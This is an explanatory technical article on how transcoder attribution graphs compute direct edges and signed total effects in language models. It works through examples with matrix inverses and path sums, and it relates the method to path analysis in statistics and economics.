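# How direct effects add up to total influence in transcoder attribution graphs

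## Attribution graphs and what one edge measures

An attribution graph maps the steps a language model took to produce its next word on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, internal features that were active while the model processed them, and the candidate next words. Each edge has a number, the amount that one node directly added to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work internally, use these graphs to form hypotheses about which features affected an output and through which paths.

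*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the method its current form. It extends a technique introduced in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). In one of the Anthropic examples, an 18-layer research model completes the made-up acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, features that respond to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" have positive edges to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right places. Those letter features have positive edges to features that promote the whole token "DAG". Each edge covers only one step, so measuring a feature's importance for the output requires a sum over chains of edges. That sum is meaningful only if each edge has an exact meaning.

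### The model underneath the graph

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers, its embedding. A transformer, the standard design for such models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and a layer changes it only by adding to it. In the notation of Dunefsky and colleagues, slightly shortened, layer $l$ makes two additions at position $t$:

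$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big).$$

The layer's attention heads $h$ make the first addition, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) makes the second. Nothing overwrites the residual stream, so its value at any depth is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components, and the whole method depends on this.

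Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. A head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed OV (output-value) matrix and sums the results using these weights. The QK (query-key) circuit, which computes the pattern, is nonlinear, but once the pattern is known, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors.

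The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Before every attention or MLP block, a normalization step divides the residual vector by a measure of its size. After the last block, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's unembedding vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

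### Transcoders

The MLPs are the obstacle to a readable account. Most neurons are polysemantic, which means that a single neuron fires for many unrelated concepts, probably because a model must represent far more concepts than it has neurons. A transcoder is a wider network that imitates an MLP with units that are easier to interpret. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

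Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). Its preactivation is the dot product of its encoder vector with $x$, plus its encoder bias. The activation function, ReLU, keeps positive preactivations unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each active feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the output.

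Dunefsky and colleagues train the transcoder to keep both the squared distance between $\text{TC}(x)$ and the true MLP output and the sum of the activations small. The penalty on activations drives most of them to zero. In the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features were active on each token. Such sparse features are often easy to label. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random transcoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M together with 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. Without knowing which were which, they looked at the texts that most strongly activated each feature. They found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

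A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector of activations from that same vector, whereas a transcoder reconstructs an MLP's output from its input. The two were about equally interpretable, but transcoders are much better for tracing how features affect each other. An autoencoder feature before an MLP affects one after it through all the MLP's neurons, and the strength of that connection, measured by a derivative, changes with every input. A transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear step, so the computation between two transcoder features in different layers is mostly addition.

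The transcoder in the equations above is per-layer: each MLP has its own, and a feature contributes only to the output of that MLP. Ameisen and colleagues prefer cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore collects contributions from all features up to that layer:

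$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. These transcoders use JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that sets a preactivation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

The choice of transcoder affects which effects count as direct. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing the same signal to the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features at layer 1, which act on distant layers in one step. This makes the graph much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the original model may really use the longer chain, in which case the shorter graph misdescribes its mechanism.

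### The local replacement model and its nodes

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoder reconstructions produces a replacement model that roughly copies the original. Errors at one layer disturb the input of the next and compound. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of a varied set of test prompts. The set excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence.

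Ameisen and colleagues get an exact match by building a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalization denominators, and the gap between each true MLP output and its reconstruction. The local replacement model uses the recorded patterns and denominators as constants and adds the gaps back in. On that prompt, its activations and logits equal those of the original, but this does not prove that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

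The attribution graph describes this local model. It has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The embedding of one prompt token | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active transcoder feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP output, at one position, that the transcoder missed | No | Yes |
| Output | The logit of one candidate next token | Yes | No |

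A feature has one node for each token on which it is active. For outputs, Ameisen and colleagues include the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, with a maximum of ten. In the cases they study, fewer than three were enough. Error nodes have no interpretation and no incoming edges, so any chain traced back to one stops there. They can also have large effects. In the acronym graph, the third-strongest input to one of the features that promote "DA" is an error node from layer 12.

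### From source to target

Take the simplest case, two per-layer features at the same token position, with the source $s$ in an earlier layer than the target $t$. The source has activation $a_s$, so it adds $a_s$ times its decoder vector to the residual stream. The target's preactivation is a dot product between its encoder vector and the residual stream. Leaving attention aside, and treating the normalization factor as one, the source contributes

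$$a_s \,\big(f_{\text{dec},s} \cdot f_{\text{enc},t}\big).$$

The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the trained transcoders, so it describes a connection that is the same on every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues used this to characterize features without looking at any text. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, they computed the dot product of its encoder vector with the embedding of every token. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects European, mainly Polish, surnames.

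The general definition of an edge keeps the same form. For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$, the edge weight, or direct effect, is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of the source times a weight that is fixed for the prompt. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's preactivation with respect to the source's activation in the local replacement model, counting only routes that pass through no other feature. An edge is therefore a signed number. A negative one means that the source pushed the target's preactivation down.

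A direct edge combines all the routes from source to target that pass through no other MLP feature. The source's output can stay in the residual stream until the target's encoder picks it up, or one or more attention heads can carry it part of the way. When source and target sit at different token positions, every route must include at least one attention head, because the residual stream does not cross between positions. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for Michael Jordan have direct edges to the logit for "basketball", although the model makes its prediction several tokens later. Attention heads carry their output across those tokens without involving another MLP feature.

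A cross-layer source adds another sum. It writes to many layers, and every decoder vector that enters the residual stream before the target takes its input counts towards the edge. Ameisen and colleagues put the whole calculation into one formula:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{T}\, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

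Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and target, and $c_s$ and $c_t$ are their token positions. $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the decoder vector the source uses to write to layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ contains the derivatives of the residual stream at the target's position and layer with respect to the residual stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$. The triangle means that attention patterns and normalization denominators are frozen at their recorded values and that no derivative passes through an MLP output. The remaining operations are addition and multiplication by constants, so the source's effect is proportional to its activation.

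For a per-layer source, only the term $\ell = \ell_s$ remains. Embedding and error nodes have no activation, so the embedding vector or error vector replaces activation times decoder. The Jacobian is a sum over routes. Each step of a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and the recorded attention weight.

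In an invented example, a cross-layer source at layer 3 has activation 4, and its target is at layer 5 on the same token. The source's decoder vectors for layers 3 and 4 count toward the edge, but the one for layer 5 does not, because the target takes its input before that layer's MLP adds its output. Through the residual stream alone, the two vectors that count have dot products of 0.30 and 0.10 with the target's encoder vector. One attention head at layer 5 also gives this token an attention weight of 0.5 on itself. The sum of the two decoder vectors, after passing through the head's OV matrix, has a dot product of −0.20 with the encoder vector, so the head contributes 0.5 × (−0.20) = −0.10. The fixed weight is 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the edge is 4 × 0.30 = 1.2. The graph shows only the 1.2, so routes of opposite sign may have cancelled within a single edge.

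A single backward pass, the procedure that also computes derivatives during training, gives all the edges into one target node at once, so there is no need to compute each route separately. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) provide an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, that repeats this pass for each target node and works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They stress that the resulting direct effects are exact, whereas earlier gradient methods for other kinds of features gave estimates. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) report in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a graph for a Qwen-3 model takes between a few seconds and a minute or two.

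An edge is exact only with the frozen parts held fixed. It measures what an attention head carried from one position to another, but doesn't explain why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this loss with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from features for the token "Sally" to the output "Sally". It does not show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which presumably directed attention to the right place. Anthropic's researchers have since introduced a way to decompose attention in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, and Neuronpedia (2026), an online platform for interpretability tools, lists a graph generator that includes QK tracing. The edges discussed here are those of the original method, which holds attention patterns fixed.

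### Incoming edges add up to the preactivation

Since the residual stream is a sum and every route is linear, the edges into a target add up. Ameisen and colleagues write their transcoder without biases, and in that setting the preactivation $h_t$ of a feature is the sum of all its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

For embedding and error nodes, which have no activation, $a_s$ is taken to be one. The paper's formula sums only $w_{s\to t}$, but its definition of an edge includes the activation, so the sum should too. Without it, a barely active source would count as much as a strongly active one with the same weight.

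Most transcoders in use do have biases, and these need a place in the accounts. The target's encoder bias goes straight into its preactivation and comes from no other node. A decoder bias is a constant vector that an upstream transcoder adds to the residual stream whatever the input, and it reaches the target by the same routes as everything else. Any biases in the original model's attention blocks behave in the same way. Collecting all of these into one constant $\beta_t$ gives

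$$h_t = \beta_t + \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}.$$

Dunefsky and colleagues treat learned bias vectors as nodes without inputs, so the incoming contributions to a node add up to its full value. In the graphs of Hanna and Ameisen, only embeddings and errors are nodes without inputs. The error is the gap between the MLP output and a reconstruction that already includes the decoder bias, so the error nodes do not include that bias. The sum of a node's incoming edges therefore differs from its preactivation by $\beta_t$. The edges are unaffected because $\beta_t$ does not depend on how active any feature is.

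If the target in this example has two more incoming edges, 0.9 and −0.4, and a constant of −0.5, its preactivation is 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.2. The first edge equals the entire preactivation even though other terms contribute, because those terms sum to zero. Since edges can be positive or negative, a single edge can equal or exceed the total.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, an active feature's activation equals its preactivation, so the same sum of edges also gives its activation. If an upstream change pushes the preactivation below the threshold, the feature switches off and its activation is zero, regardless of the sum.

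Output nodes follow the same rule, except that Hanna and Ameisen replace the encoder vector with the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector of the vocabulary. Apart from constants, the incoming edges then sum to the amount by which the token's logit exceeds the average logit. Subtracting the average loses no information about the probabilities, because they depend only on differences between logits. A source that raises every logit equally has an edge of zero to each output node.

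### Units, and the limits of a single edge

An edge has the units of its target's preactivation, so we can rank or add edges into the same target, but edges into different features do not share a scale. For example, suppose we multiply a feature's encoder vector, encoder bias and threshold by ten and divide its decoder vectors by ten. The feature still fires on the same inputs and adds the same vectors to the residual stream, so the transcoder's output does not change. The feature's outgoing edges also stay the same, because its activation is ten times as large and its outgoing weights are a tenth as large. But every incoming edge becomes ten times as large.

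Training does little to fix the scale of a feature's activation. In the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use, the reconstruction term depends only on the transcoder's output, and the sparsity term depends on the activation multiplied by the size of the decoder vectors, which the rescaling doesn't change. So we can't tell which connection is more important by comparing an edge of 2.0 into one feature with an edge of 0.5 into another. Edges into different output nodes can be compared, because logits share a common scale.

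Edges that go straight to an output logit miss too much of a feature's influence, even though they all have the same units and concern the quantity of interest. In the acronym graph, the features for "Analytics" contribute to the "DAG" logit mostly through intermediate features at layer 13 and beyond that promote "A", "DA" and "DAG".

Hanna and Ameisen tested a similar case by intervention. On prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 models have features for the coming word "accountant", and those features help the model choose "an" over "a". When the researchers multiplied these features' activations by five and let the rest of the network respond, the models did far better on examples that call for "an". When they froze all other features, so that only direct effects remained, the same change hurt performance as often as it helped. Much of the effect passes through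 other features that promote "a" or "an".

A feature's indirect effects travel along chains of edges. Each chain contributes the product of the fixed weights along it, scaled by the activation at its start. In the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features are active per token, so a twenty-token prompt has about 4,700 feature nodes. An edge can run only from an earlier layer to a later one, and only to the same or a later position. If the features are spread evenly, about a quarter of the 22 million ordered pairs qualify, so the graph has more than five million edges before pruning, and these form a very large number of chains.

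## Adding signed effects over all paths

Five million edges form far too many paths to list, but the contributions of all the paths can be added up exactly by treating the local replacement model as a set of linear equations, one per node, and solving them together.

### One equation for the whole graph

Let $a_t$ be the value of node $t$: the activation of a feature, the logit of an output node, or one for an embedding or error node. Collect the fixed weights in a matrix $W$ with a row for each target and a column for each source, so that $W_{ts} = w_{s\to t}$. For active features and output nodes, the incoming edges and the constant $\beta_t$ add up to $a_t$, so

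$$a_t = b_t + \sum_s W_{ts}\,a_s, \qquad\text{or, for all nodes at once,}\qquad a = Wa + b.$$

Here $b_t$ is $\beta_t$ for features and output nodes. For embedding and error nodes, $b_t$ is 1 and their rows of $W$ contain only zeros.

The equation is valid only while the same features stay active. With the active set fixed, we can move $Wa$ to the left-hand side and solve:

$$(I-W)\,a = b, \qquad a = (I-W)^{-1}b.$$

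The entry of $(I-W)^{-1}$ in row $t$ and column $s$ is the amount by which $t$ rises when the value of $s$ rises by one and every active feature between them responds. Multiplying it by the source's activation gives the signed total effect:

$$T_{s\to t} = a_s\,\big[(I-W)^{-1}\big]_{ts}.$$

The direct edge from $s$ to $t$ has the same form, $a_s W_{ts}$, with $W$ in place of the inverse. If we set $s$ to zero and let the change propagate through the linear system, $t$ falls by exactly $T_{s\to t}$.

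The inverse contains every path because of how matrices multiply. The entry of $W^2$ for source $s$ and target $t$ is $\sum_m W_{tm}W_{ms}$, which is the product of the two weights along each two-edge path from $s$ to $t$, summed over all the nodes $m$ where the path could stop on the way. In the same way, $W^3$ covers the three-edge paths, and so on. The inverse is the sum of all these powers:

$$(I-W)^{-1} = I + W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots$$

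The identity matrix $I$ stands for the path of length zero from a node to itself.

### A four-node example

An example graph has an embedding $e$, two features $p$ and $q$, and one output logit $y$, with values 1, 4, 3 and 5 respectively. Feature $p$ is in an earlier layer than $q$, and all the constants $\beta$ are zero.

| Edge | Direct effect | Activation of source | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
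| e → p | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| e → q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e → y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p → q | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| p → y | −2 | 4 | −0.5 |
| q → y | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The incoming edges add up as they should: $q$ receives 1 + 2 = 3, and $y$ receives 1 − 2 + 6 = 5. With the nodes in the order $e, p, q, y$, the weights and the inverse are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\4&0&0&0\\1&0.5&0&0\\1&-0.5&2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-W)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\4&1&0&0\\3&0.5&1&0\\5&0.5&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

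The bottom row of the inverse gives each node's effect on the logit per unit of activation. Multiplying by the activations gives total effects of 1 × 5 = 5 for $e$, 4 × 0.5 = 2 for $p$ and 3 × 2 = 6 for $q$.

Feature $p$ has a direct effect of −2 on the logit and contributes 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4 through $q$. Its total effect is −2 + 4 = +2, the opposite sign from its direct edge. Setting $p$ to zero confirms this. Feature $q$ drops from 3 to 1, so its edge to the logit drops from 6 to 2, and the −2 edge disappears. The logit becomes 1 + 2 = 3, which is 2 lower than before.

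Four paths lead from $e$ to the logit. The direct edge contributes 1, the path through $p$ alone contributes −2, the path through $q$ alone contributes 2, and the path through both contributes 4, for a total effect of 5. The two-edge paths cancel, so the entry of $W^2$ for $e$ and the logit is zero even though both paths exist. A total effect can also be zero because paths cancel. *Regression graphs and sparsity-inducing reparametrizations* (2024) makes this point about statistical graphs, where a zero total effect rules out a path only if no cancellation has taken place.

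The nodes' total effects on the logit need not sum to the logit. In the example they sum to 5 + 2 + 6 = 13, although the logit is 5, because the path $e \to p \to q \to y$ counts towards all three nodes. Adding total effects can therefore give the wrong effect for a group of features. The total effects of $p$ and $q$ sum to 8, but setting both features to zero lowers the logit by only 4, from 5 to 1. *Counterfactual Reasoning with Disjunctive Knowledge in a Linear Structural Equation Model* (2017) avoids this double counting by defining the effect of each group member to exclude any path that passes through another member. Feature $p$ then contributes only its direct effect of −2 and $q$ contributes 6, which gives the correct sum of 4.

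### Why raw edges need rescaling

An attribution graph stores edges, not fixed weights, so it is tempting to multiply the edges along a path. For $p \to q \to y$ that gives 2 × 6 = 12, three times the true contribution. The edge of 6 is the effect of $q$'s whole activation of 3, and $p$ supplied only 2 of those 3 units. It should therefore get two thirds of the 6:

$$\frac{A_{p\to q}}{a_q}\,A_{q\to y} = \frac{2}{3}\times 6 = 4.$$

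The same rule applies to longer paths. Every edge that enters an intermediate feature needs dividing by that feature's activation, and only the last edge stays as it is:

$$a_s\,w_{s\to m_1}w_{m_1\to m_2}\cdots w_{m_k\to t} = \frac{A_{s\to m_1}}{a_{m_1}}\cdot\frac{A_{m_1\to m_2}}{a_{m_2}}\cdots A_{m_k\to t}.$$

Without the division, errors grow with the length of the path. The raw products for the four paths from $e$ are 1, −8, 6 and 48, which add up to 47, but the logit is 5. Raw products also depend on the arbitrary scale of each feature. Scaling $q$ up by a factor of ten raises the raw product for $p \to q \to y$ from 12 to 120, while the correct formula still gives 20/30 × 6 = 4.

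Dividing every edge by its target's activation gives a matrix of signed shares,

$$P_{ts} = \frac{A_{s\to t}}{a_t} = \frac{W_{ts}\,a_s}{a_t}.$$

In the example, $e$ supplies a third of $q$ and $p$ supplies two thirds. The logit gets a share of 0.2 from $e$, −0.4 from $p$ and 1.2 from $q$. Each target's shares sum to one if there are no constants, and to $1-\beta_t/a_t$ otherwise.

An input's share of a feature's activation can exceed 100% when other inputs reduce that activation. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this in GPT-2 Small with a feature that is active inside square brackets. In text with nested brackets, an earlier feature for the opening bracket contributed 104.1% of the activation inside the outer pair and 102.6% inside the inner pair. After the inner pair closed, the opening-bracket feature's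 share was 314.2%, because a feature for the closing bracket was now suppressing the target.

Switching from weights to shares is only a change of units. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix with the activations $a_t$ on its diagonal, then $P = D^{-1}WD$, and

$$(I-P)^{-1} = D^{-1}(I-W)^{-1}D, \qquad T_{s\to t} = a_t\,\big[(I-P)^{-1}\big]_{ts}.$$

For $p$ and the logit, the sum of shares is −0.4 + (2/3 × 1.2) = 0.4. Multiplying this by the logit's value of 5 gives 2, the same total effect as before. A total effect is therefore the sum over fixed weights times the source's activation or, equivalently, the sum over shares times the target's value.

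A barely active feature can have very large shares. If its inputs are 2.00 and −1.99, its activation is 0.01 and the shares are 200 and −199. These shares don't inflate the total effects, because the feature's outgoing edges are proportional to the same 0.01, which cancels the division. If a logit is exactly zero, its shares are undefined because they require dividing by zero. Output nodes have no outgoing edges, so leaving the last edge of each path undivided avoids this problem, as does working with $W$ from the start.

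### Why the sum is finite

In an attribution graph, the series of matrix powers stops after finitely many terms, so its sum is always finite. This is true even though some of the weights in the example are greater than one, which would make the series diverge in many other networks.

Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so a path can visit at most one feature in each layer, however many tokens the prompt has. The 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues has no MLP in its lowest layer, so its transcoder has 17 layers of features. The longest possible path starts at an embedding, passes through one feature in each of the 17 layers and ends at a logit, which makes 18 edges. The nineteenth power of $W$ sums over paths of 19 edges, so it is zero.

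If $K$ is the length of the longest path, multiplying out gives

$$(I-W)(I+W+\cdots+W^K) = I - W^{K+1} = I.$$

So the finite sum is exactly the inverse of $I-W$, whatever the size of the weights. When the nodes are in layer order, as in the example, all the non-zero entries of $W$ lie below the diagonal. $I-W$ then has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is one and it always has an inverse.

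The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* rebuilds the method in a toy model with eight layers and no attention. In a graph of 306 active nodes from that model, the eighth power of the edge matrix was exactly zero. The post uses unsigned, normalized edges, but only the pattern of zeros matters here, and $W$ has the same pattern. The incoming edges also reproduced every preactivation to within rounding error, about $10^{-15}$.

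A transformer processing a single next-token prediction has no loops. If it did, the sum over paths could diverge. Suppose $q$ in the example also fed back into $p$ with weight $g$. Each trip around the loop would multiply a signal by $0.5g$. If $g$ is 1, each trip adds half as much as the one before, and the series converges. If $g$ is 2, every trip adds the same amount, and $I-W$ has no inverse. If $g$ is 6, the inverse exists, but the series diverges, so the inverse is no longer the sum over paths.

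### Trillions of paths, thousands of edges

In the 18-layer model, a token has an average of 88 active features across 17 layers, or about five per layer if they are spread evenly. At each of these layers, a path from the final token's embedding to the logit can either skip the layer or pass through one of that token's active features. This gives about $6.2^{17}$, or 28 trillion, possible paths through the final token alone, all made from the same 3,800 or so edges.

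The paths overlap so much that we can add them up by visiting each edge once. Choose a target $t$ and let $r_s$ be the total effect of one unit of $s$ on it. Set $r_t = 1$ and work backwards through the layers with

$$r_s = \sum_m r_m\,W_{ms}.$$

When the calculation reaches $s$, each $r_m$ already includes the effects of all paths from $m$ to the target, so it doesn't need to trace them again. In the example, $r_y = 1$ and $r_q = 2$. For $p$, the direct weight of −0.5 plus 0.5 × 2 gives $r_p = 0.5$. For $e$, the sum is 1 + (1 × 2) + (4 × 0.5) = 5. These are the entries in the bottom row of the inverse. With five million edges, the same procedure takes about five million multiplications, which is trivial for a computer. The full inverse is needed only to find the total effect of every node on every other node.

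This procedure is the backward pass of network training, applied to the graph. Ge and colleagues use it to compute a node's attribution score, which is the node's activation times the gradient of the target with respect to that activation. This score equals the signed total effect. It gives the exact effect of removing a node in the linear system, but only an approximation in an ordinary network, where the gradient changes as the activation is reduced to zero.

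If a graph comes from Hanna and colleagues' library, we must first divide each edge by its source's activation to recover $W$. We leave edges from embedding and error nodes unchanged.

### Where the calculation comes from

The geneticist Sewall Wright developed the method of path coefficients around 1920 to separate the causes of variation in traits. According to *Algebraic Problems in Structural Equation Modeling* (2016), the practice of drawing a system of linear equations as a graph, with an arrow for each coefficient that can be nonzero, goes back to Wright's work. A path coefficient is a regression weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the cause and divided by that of the effect. The same rescaling, with activations in place of standard deviations, turns fixed weights into shares. Both rescalings put all the numbers on a common scale without changing the sum over paths.

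Wright's approach grew into linear structural equation models, which social scientists and statisticians use to describe how variables cause one another. Nowzohour, Maathuis and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Equivalence and Structure Learning for Bow-free Acyclic Path Diagrams*, write such a model as $X = BX + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ contains the influences from outside the system. They define the total causal effect of one variable on another as the change in the expected value of the second when an experimenter sets the value of the first. This effect is an entry of $(I-B)^{-1}$, which exists because the graph has no cycles. García-Puente, Spielvogel and Sullivant (2010), in *Identifying Causal Effects with Computer Algebra*, equivalently calculate the total effect by multiplying the coefficients along each directed path from the first variable to the second and adding the products.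 They call each product a path-specific effect.

The analogy is limited by two differences. A statistical total effect is measured per unit of the cause, whereas a total effect in an attribution graph compares a feature's actual activation with zero and so includes the factor $a_s$. The larger difference is the source of the coefficients. Statisticians have to infer them from data, and hidden common causes can make that impossible. García-Puente and colleagues' paper is about when the data determine an effect. An attribution graph doesn't have this problem, because its coefficients come directly from the transcoder's weights and the recorded attention patterns.

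The same inverse appears in Wassily Leontief's input–output analysis in economics. Making cars requires steel, making steel requires coal, and mining coal requires machinery that contains steel. If $C$ lists the inputs that each industry needs per unit of output, and $d$ is consumer demand, then total production $x$ satisfies $x = Cx + d$, so $x = (I-C)^{-1}d$. To find $C$ from a table of sales between industries, economists divide each sale by the buying industry's total output, which corresponds to dividing an edge by the activation of its target. Without this division, multiplying sales figures or edges along a chain gives meaningless results.

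In sociology, Leo Katz proposed a path sum in 1953 to measure a person's status from the endorsements they receive and those their endorsers receive in turn. People can endorse each other in circles, so Katz multiplied each step by a damping factor $\alpha$ to make long paths count for less. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) explains that the sum converges if $\alpha$ is less than $1/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. *Spectral Ranking* (2009), a history of such measures, credits Katz with the damping and Charles Hubbell, who published in 1965, with adding a term for status from outside the group.

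Hubbell's version resembles the attribution graph more closely, since it has both an outside input, like $b$, and negative weights. *PageRank* (2010) describes a member whom the others judge only negatively but who has a positive opinion of himself. His self-endorsement lowers his status further, because it feeds his negative score back to him. Such a loop cannot occur in an attribution graph. Hubbell's series converges only if the spectral radius is below one. The spectral radius of an attribution graph is always zero, so the signed sum needs no damping factor.

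### Tracing only the strongest paths

The two groups that first traced circuits through transcoders in 2024 wanted a circuit small enough for a person to read. They therefore chose what to keep as they traced, and did not present their results as a sum over all paths.

Dunefsky and colleagues follow individual paths backwards from a target. They start with the target feature's encoder vector $f'$ and take its dot product with the output of each earlier component. When the path steps back to a transcoder feature $i$, they replace the vector with

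$$f = \big(f' \cdot f_{\text{dec},i}\big)\,f_{\text{enc},i}.$$

The new vector is the encoder vector of feature $i$, multiplied by the fixed weight between $i$ and the previous feature. After several steps, the vector includes the product of all the weights on the path so far. Its dot product with another component's output gives that component's contribution along this path. A step through an attention head multiplies the vector by the transpose of the head's OV matrix and by the recorded attention weight. Heads therefore appear as separate steps on these paths, whereas the later attribution graphs include their effects in the edges.

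The first procedure limits the number of paths by keeping only the $N$ extensions of each path with the highest contributions, then the best $N$ overall, and repeating this for a chosen number of steps. A second procedure merges the surviving paths into a graph and gives each node the sum of its contributions over all distinct paths that start there. Many paths share the same final steps, so it records the path segments it has already counted to avoid counting them twice. If all paths survived, these sums would equal the signed total effects.

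Selecting paths can distort the sums considerably. The published pseudocode ranks contributions by their signed value, so it drops strongly negative paths first. In the four-node example with $N = 2$, the search begins at the logit and keeps $q$ (6) and $e$ (1) but drops $p$'s direct edge (−2). It then finds $p \to q \to y$, which contributes 4, and two more paths from $e$, which contribute 2 and 4. The merged graph therefore gives $p$ an effect of 4 instead of the true total of 2, and $e$ an effect of 7 instead of 5. Selection can also remove a feature that acts through hundreds of weak paths, even if its total effect is large.

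Still, strong paths can be informative. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by trying to work out what a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small responds to without reading any text that activates it. The paths led back to features for semicolons on the current token and for surnames, years and opening parentheses on earlier tokens. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most confirmed this. Many of those texts had a comma before the year, but no path had led to a comma feature. The comma indeed made little difference, since the feature's activation in the original model was 12.5 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.1 on "(Leisman 1976;".

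The researchers guessed wrong about a second layer-8 feature. Its paths led to features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", so they guessed that it fires on past-tense synonyms of "catch". It fired only on "caught", and mainly as a participle. Its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLPs, these values became 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had preserved little of the distinction, so no method of adding up paths could have recovered it from them.

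Ge and colleagues select nodes instead of paths. In the simple version, one backward pass computes every node's signed total effect, and they then discard the nodes that score below a threshold $\tau$. In their preferred version, Hierarchical Attribution, they discard each low-scoring node during the pass, before upstream nodes can receive credit for paths through it. With $\tau = 2.5$ in the four-node example, they keep $q$, which scores 6, and discard $p$, which scores 2. The embedding $e$ keeps only its direct path and its path through $q$, so its score is 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 5.

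That 3 is also the value of the logit in the graph without $p$. Ge and colleagues prove that in their graphs, which have no constants, the scores of the nodes without inputs always add up to the value of the target. This follows from $a = (I-W)^{-1}b$, since $b$ is then non-zero only for those nodes. With this result, they can measure how much of a logit a circuit accounts for without running the model again. They tested both versions on 20 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". Across 30 thresholds, circuits from Hierarchical Attribution consistently recovered more of the logit than circuits of the same size from the simple version.

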